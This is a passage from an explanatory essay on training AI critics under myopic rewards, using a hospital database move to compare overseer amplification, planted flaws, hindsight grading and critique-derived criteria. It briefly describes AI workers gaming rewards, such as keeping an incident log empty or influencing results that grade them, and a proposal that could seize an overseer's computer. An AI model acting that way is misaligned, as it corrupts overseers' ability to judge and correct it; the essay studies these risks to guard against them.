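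In his essay on approval-directed agents, also on Arbital, Christiano says the process requires overseers who approve of moving to stronger overseers and can recognize the right improvements. The second condition is hard to meet because a better overseer will approve some objections that the present one rejects, and the present one may think this is a mistake. For example, a planner who thinks staff always follow instructions might see an assisted panel approve three warnings about staff and conclude that the panel is gullible.

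In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano describes how assistants could help an overseer who sometimes reviews an AI system's proposed actions before they happen. He worries that the action with the highest approval may be one the overseer misunderstands. Other AI systems of similar ability could point out the misunderstanding and find the strongest objections to the action. Slightly weaker ones could look for problems in the approval process beforehand, which matters most when the damage would be irreversible, for example if a proposal could take over the overseer's computer as soon as someone viewed it. Christiano thinks these safeguards are plausibly enough, though he would be more comfortable with a system that didn't look for clever ways to exploit its users.

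There is little direct evidence that the induction works. Burns and colleagues reported "signs of life" when a small model supervised an intermediate one, which then supervised a large one. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a planner with an assistant could keep up with a better worker.

The induction also breaks down if the assistant and the worker make the same mistakes. Suppose the planner alone approves half of the worker's invalid objections. If the assistant exposes 80% of them, the false-approval rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Now suppose both systems learned about the dosage software from the same outdated manual, or share other such errors, and the assistant therefore believes 60% of the worker's invalid objections. It exposes 80% of the rest, and the false-approval rate is

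$$0.5\times(0.6+0.4\times0.2)=0.34$$

Training makes this worse, because the worker will repeat whichever invalid objections get through. If the assistant shares all of the worker's remaining mistakes, the rate returns to 0.5, and the next assistant may inherit the same beliefs. The planner would see two systems agree and feel more confident. Using assistants built from different models should help but may not be enough, since twelve rounds of checks missed the error in the Manin constant proof. A test copy of the dosage software would expose a mistake in the manual regardless of what the two systems believed.

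This method doesn't need results, so training can stay myopic. The assistant's reward also has to come immediately, because rewarding it for a weekend without incidents would give it a reason to keep the incident log empty. Christiano suggests that an agent could also advise its overseer on how to define a better overseer. An agent rewarded for its future scores might recommend a lenient overseer, but myopic training would not reward that advice for the scores that followed.

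### Planting flaws in sound plans

CriticGPT's trainers made grading easier by inserting bugs into code, and a hospital could do the same with plans. Suppose its laboratory moved to a new database two years ago without trouble. Someone could delete the step in that move's plan that connected the laboratory's alarms to the new database, and write down the change. If the AI then objects that the alarms will stop when the old database is shut down, a grader who knows nothing about laboratory alarms can score the objection within a minute by comparing it with the note.

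Nobody carries out the damaged plan, so it has no result for the worker to influence, and training stays myopic.

The worker also has to see undamaged plans, or it will learn that objecting always pays. Suppose the hospital mixes in an equal number of intact copies. It pays 1 when the worker names a planted flaw and deducts 1 when the worker alleges the same flaw in an intact copy. A worker that always alleges the flaw averages zero, as does one that never speaks. One that catches 80% of planted flaws and raises a false alarm on 15% of intact copies averages

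$$\frac{0.80-0.15}{2}=0.325$$

The intact copies should also contain harmless edits. Otherwise the worker may learn to spot signs of editing, such as a gap in the task numbers, instead of learning about alarms.

Some of the worker's objections will concern flaws that nobody planted. These flaws may be real even if the plan went well, because someone on the ward may have quietly worked around them. Marking all such objections wrong would teach the worker to ignore real flaws, but leaving them unscored would let it invent flaws without penalty. A planner could grade them in the usual way, but those grades would again be limited by the planner's judgment.

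Planted flaws can also measure how good the graders are. Approval figures from real objections don't show how many valid ones people reject, but when the hospital plants the flaws, it knows which objections are valid. It could build the rounding error into 20 old plans and show planners a correct objection to each. If they accept six, their recognition rate for that kind of flaw is about 0.3. If they also accept the same objection to two of 20 intact copies, their false-approval rate is about 0.1. These small samples give only rough estimates, but they could reveal a blind spot before months of low scores teach the worker to stop mentioning that kind of flaw.

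Somebody has to think of a flaw before planting it. A planner who expects staff to follow instructions won't write a plan that fails because nurses keep private paper lists. Pharmacists and nurses could plant flaws the planner would miss, but the flaws would still be limited to what the hospital's staff can imagine together. An AI system could suggest stranger changes, but someone would have to decide whether each change damages the plan, which is the same problem the planner started with.

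Flaws that spread across a whole plan are also hard to plant. To create the conflict between patients' old and new records, someone would have to change the order of many departments' moves and keep everything else consistent. Deleting a step is much easier. If most of the planted flaws are deleted steps, the worker will mostly learn to look for missing steps, as CriticGPT did with its inserted bugs.

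### Grading on finished plans

Results show flaws that no one thought of in advance. A hospital can use results without rewarding the worker for influencing them if it trains the worker on finished projects. Suppose a regional health authority has kept the files of 40 completed database moves. It shows the worker each plan as it stood two days before the switch-off. The worker raises objections, and a grader who has read the incident reports scores the objections.

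The worker can't gain by steering the result, for the following reasons:

1. The move was over before the worker read the plan.
2. Nothing the worker writes can change what happened.
3. The score depends only on the objection, the grader and that fixed history.
4. The worker can therefore raise its score only by identifying the plan's flaws more accurately or by impressing the grader.

Let $P(y\mid \text{do}(o))$ be the probability that the project ends with result $y$ if the worker raises objection $o$. For a finished plan,

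$$P(y\mid \text{do}(o))=P(y)\quad\text{for every } o$$

In a live project the two sides can differ, which is how the worker in the earlier example benefited from complaining that the incident form was too long. But if an archived project has already logged 31 incidents on a long form, complaining about the form can't reduce that number.

Grading objections to finished plans can reward warnings that a planner would have rejected in advance. If the files show that nurses at six of the 40 hospitals kept private paper lists after the first outage, even a planner who expects nurses to obey can approve a warning about such lists in those cases. The worker may then give the same warning in a live project. The planner could still reject it there, and if the hospital keeps training the worker on live scores, those rejections will gradually undo what it learned from the finished plans.

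The fourth step leaves the worker free to mislead the grader, and grading in hindsight adds several problems. One is that information about the outcome can leak to the worker. Someone may have added a comment to the plan on the Monday after the move, such as "pharmacy connection now fixed". The worker can then score well by finding such traces, which won't exist in a live project. It may also have read about a famous failure during its earlier training. Leaks don't give the worker any influence over the past, so training stays myopic, but they make the worker look more skilled than it is. The hospital should use dated copies of the files and test the worker on moves that finished after its training data ends. Hindsight can also bias the grader. A grader who knows that the pharmacy's check failed may be too impressed by a vague warning that "some connections may be missing".

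Conditions also change. If suppliers used to close their support desks at weekends, the worker may learn from the archive that weekend moves fail, long after those desks have started opening at weekends. The worker can also change the archive, because once it takes part in live projects, its actions affect the results used to train its successors. If one version gets the incident form shortened, the next may learn from a clean log that lost records do no harm. Myopic training wouldn't reward the first version for this, but the second would still learn something false. An archive that ends before any worker took part avoids this second problem, but it gets older every year.

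The hardest problem is that a bad result doesn't show which objection was right. Suppose moves with a certain flaw go badly 60% of the time, and moves without it go badly 30% of the time for other reasons. If the grader approves every objection to a move that went badly, the recognition rate is 0.6 and the false-approval rate is 0.3. The signal strength is

$$J=0.6-0.3=0.3$$

which is half that of a planner who is right 80% of the time. If these errors are random, a worker can average them out over many plans. But if the busiest hospitals tend to move at weekends because they can't spare a weekday, the errors form a pattern, and the worker may learn to blame the weekend for trouble that came from overwork.

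An incident report that traces the cause of a failure is much better evidence for judging an objection than the plan's overall result. A finding such as "The dosage check failed at 2:10 because it was still reading from the old database" supports one particular objection. But such reports cover only what went wrong under the plan that people followed, so they can't confirm or refute an objection that the move should have waited until spring.

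### Approval after the worker's own plan has played out

Grading the worker's own project in hindsight is different because it rewards later events. Suppose the planner waits a month and then scores each step separately. The incident log is nearly empty, so the complaint about the long form now looks sensible, the Friday switch-off seems to have gone smoothly, and both get 0.9. The training procedure hasn't carried any later reward back to an earlier step, but the planner has, by letting the nearly empty log raise both scores.

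This is the same mistake as using the finished loan case to approve the summary in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, and scoring each step separately doesn't prevent it.

Christiano considered a related arrangement in his essay on Arbital. The overseer, Hugh, can rate any action at any time, including one that the agent, Arthur, didn't take. Arthur predicts the rating Hugh will eventually give each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Christiano expected that Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings. But he noted that the prediction depends on Arthur's predictions about himself, because what Arthur does now affects what Hugh does later. If Hugh waits to see the incident log before rating an action, Arthur's prediction has to include the action's effect on the log, which seems to bring back the risk of manipulation. Christiano called the arrangement promising but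 said he wouldn't want to use it when the stakes were high.

### Critics trained on experimental results

Machine-learning research can produce many finished plans, because a computer can carry out each proposal and measure the result. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed and wrote the changes, and the researchers labeled each one by running the changed program and comparing its score with the original's.

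For the first stage of training and the test, the researchers tried 20 changes to each program and sorted the results into big, medium and small wins, ties and losses. The thresholds depended partly on how the other changes to the same program did, so a small gain could count as a tie if most of the others gained more. They left out changes that didn't work at all, and any program improved by fewer than three of its 20 changes.

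The critics first learned to imitate critiques that Gemini had written about these changes. Gemini tried eight times to predict each result without seeing it, and the researchers kept a critique that got it right. If all eight were wrong, they ruled out the most common wrong answer and gave Gemini eight more tries. In the remaining 23.9% of cases, they told Gemini the result and asked for reasoning that fitted it. The labels in those cases were still sound, but Gemini wrote the reasoning with hindsight, so a critic that imitates it may learn to give confident explanations for results that nobody could have predicted.

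In the second stage, the critics predicted whether each of about 15,700 other changes had led to an improvement, a tie or a loss. They received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and -1 otherwise. The experiments were already over, so this training was myopic in the same way as training on old hospital moves.

The best critic correctly predicted whether a change would be an improvement 68.5% of the time, compared with 54.3% for Gemini without special training. That gap makes the critic look better than it was. Improvements made up 58.4% of the examples from which the researchers drew the test, so a critic that always predicted an improvement would score about 58% on a similar mix. Two DeepSeek models scored almost exactly that. The choice of test examples probably also lowered Gemini's score, because two thirds of them were changes whose results Gemini had got wrong in all eight of its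 first attempts, compared with 56% of the whole collection. A gain of about ten percentage points over always predicting an improvement is still useful, but the best critic got nearly a third of its predictions wrong.

The experiments also improved the critics beyond what imitation had taught them, raising the best critic's accuracy from 65.4% after the first stage to 68.5% after the second. But the results depended heavily on how the critics had to reason. When a smaller critic had to compare the two programs on every item of a fixed list of criteria, its accuracy at telling improvements, ties and losses apart rose from 55.6% to 60.7% in the second stage. The accuracy of a version whose reasoning was unconstrained fell from 54.6% to 40.3%, and its analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts. So rewarding correct predictions doesn't guarantee good critiques, even when the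 labels are true.

Bai and colleagues also describe a version of the problem of changing conditions. Some of their critics kept learning while another system used the critics' advice to improve a program. As the program got better, fewer changes helped, and the researchers suspect this encouraged critics to predict failure every time, which can make a critic highly accurate but useless. If a hospital's planners started writing better plans, its worker could do the opposite and score well by finding nothing wrong.

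When the researchers used a critic to train the system that proposed changes, they had the critic judge each change 16 times. They trusted its verdict if at least 13 judgments agreed, and ran an experiment otherwise. In a test of this rule, running experiments on about 30% of the changes caught about 70% of the critic's errors. A hospital could similarly save a pharmacist's time by sending only disputed objections for a day of checking. The other 30% of errors are more worrying because the critic gave the same wrong verdict at least 13 times out of 16, as it usually would if it had a blind spot.

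These critics judged small changes to programs with a numerical score, and another model had removed persuasive claims from the summaries they read. Moving a hospital's records takes months and happens once, so there would be far fewer results to learn from.

### Reusing the reasons behind human grades

Where there are no experiments to run, graders' written reasons can at least make a few careful grades more useful for training. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better one. Developers usually reward such a model only for choosing the answer that its training data marks as better. With only two options, the model can often choose correctly for bad reasons, and training then reinforces the bad critique.

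The researchers had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label for the better answer. From the critiques, a second model learned to list the key points that a good critique of any given pair should cover. A third model then checked how many of these points the new critique got right ($m$), missed ($u$) or got wrong ($e$). When the model chose the preferred answer, it earned an extra reward in proportion to

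$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that gets three of five points right, misses one and gets one wrong scores 0.67. Leaving out the wrong point would have raised the score to 0.75, so the formula discourages bluffing about points on the list, but it doesn't penalize invented concerns that aren't on it.

The researchers used the lists to train on the 48,000 comparisons as well. Average accuracy on seven tests was 69.2% for the smaller of two models and 70.3% for the larger, compared with 65.9% and 67.4% when they rewarded only the choice. Rewarding the larger model for covering key points also reduced the share of its correct choices that came with a critique missing at least half of the human's core arguments, from 25.8% to 17.1%, as judged by another AI model. More human critiques helped, but even 3,000 brought some benefit.

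A planner could similarly write reasons for 200 of 1,000 scores. A model might infer that this planner wants objections that name the affected department, include a current log and estimate how long the harm would last. It could then apply these criteria to the other 800 objections. This all happens during grading, so training stays myopic.

Having a model turn a planner's written reasons into grading criteria would make the grades more consistent, but it wouldn't show whether they were right. Li and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it matched the label in the data, and their comparisons were between answers, not plans. If the planner keeps rejecting warnings because "staff have instructions to use the new system", the model may make that reason a criterion and apply it to objections that another planner would have approved.

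### What each method can reach

The table compares these methods as the hospital might use them. Only the method in the last row loses the protection of myopic training.

| Method | Source of truth | Main cost | Effect on myopia | Flaws it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer and agent improve together | The planner's judgment with AI help | Several rounds of training, and different models to limit shared errors | Stays myopic if assistants also earn immediate rewards | Flaws the planner accepts once someone gathers the evidence |
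| Planted flaws | A note of what someone changed | Experts' time to write believable flaws | Stays myopic, since nobody carries out the plan | Flaws that somebody can think of |
| Finished plans | Recorded results, ideally with a traced cause | Dated files and investigations of many projects | Stays myopic if the worker had no part in the project | Flaws that have caused trouble before, even ones planners would have dismissed |
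| Criteria from human critiques | The planners' scores and written reasons | A few hundred or thousand careful critiques | Stays myopic | Flaws the planners already recognize, judged more consistently |
| Approval after the worker's own plan | Results that the worker could influence | Waiting for the project to end | Rewards later events | New flaws, along with ways of hiding them |

These sources don't settle whether the hospital should have replaced the old database at all. Records of forty finished moves can show what a new system costs and how often it fails, but such records can't prove that a planner's priorities are wrong.
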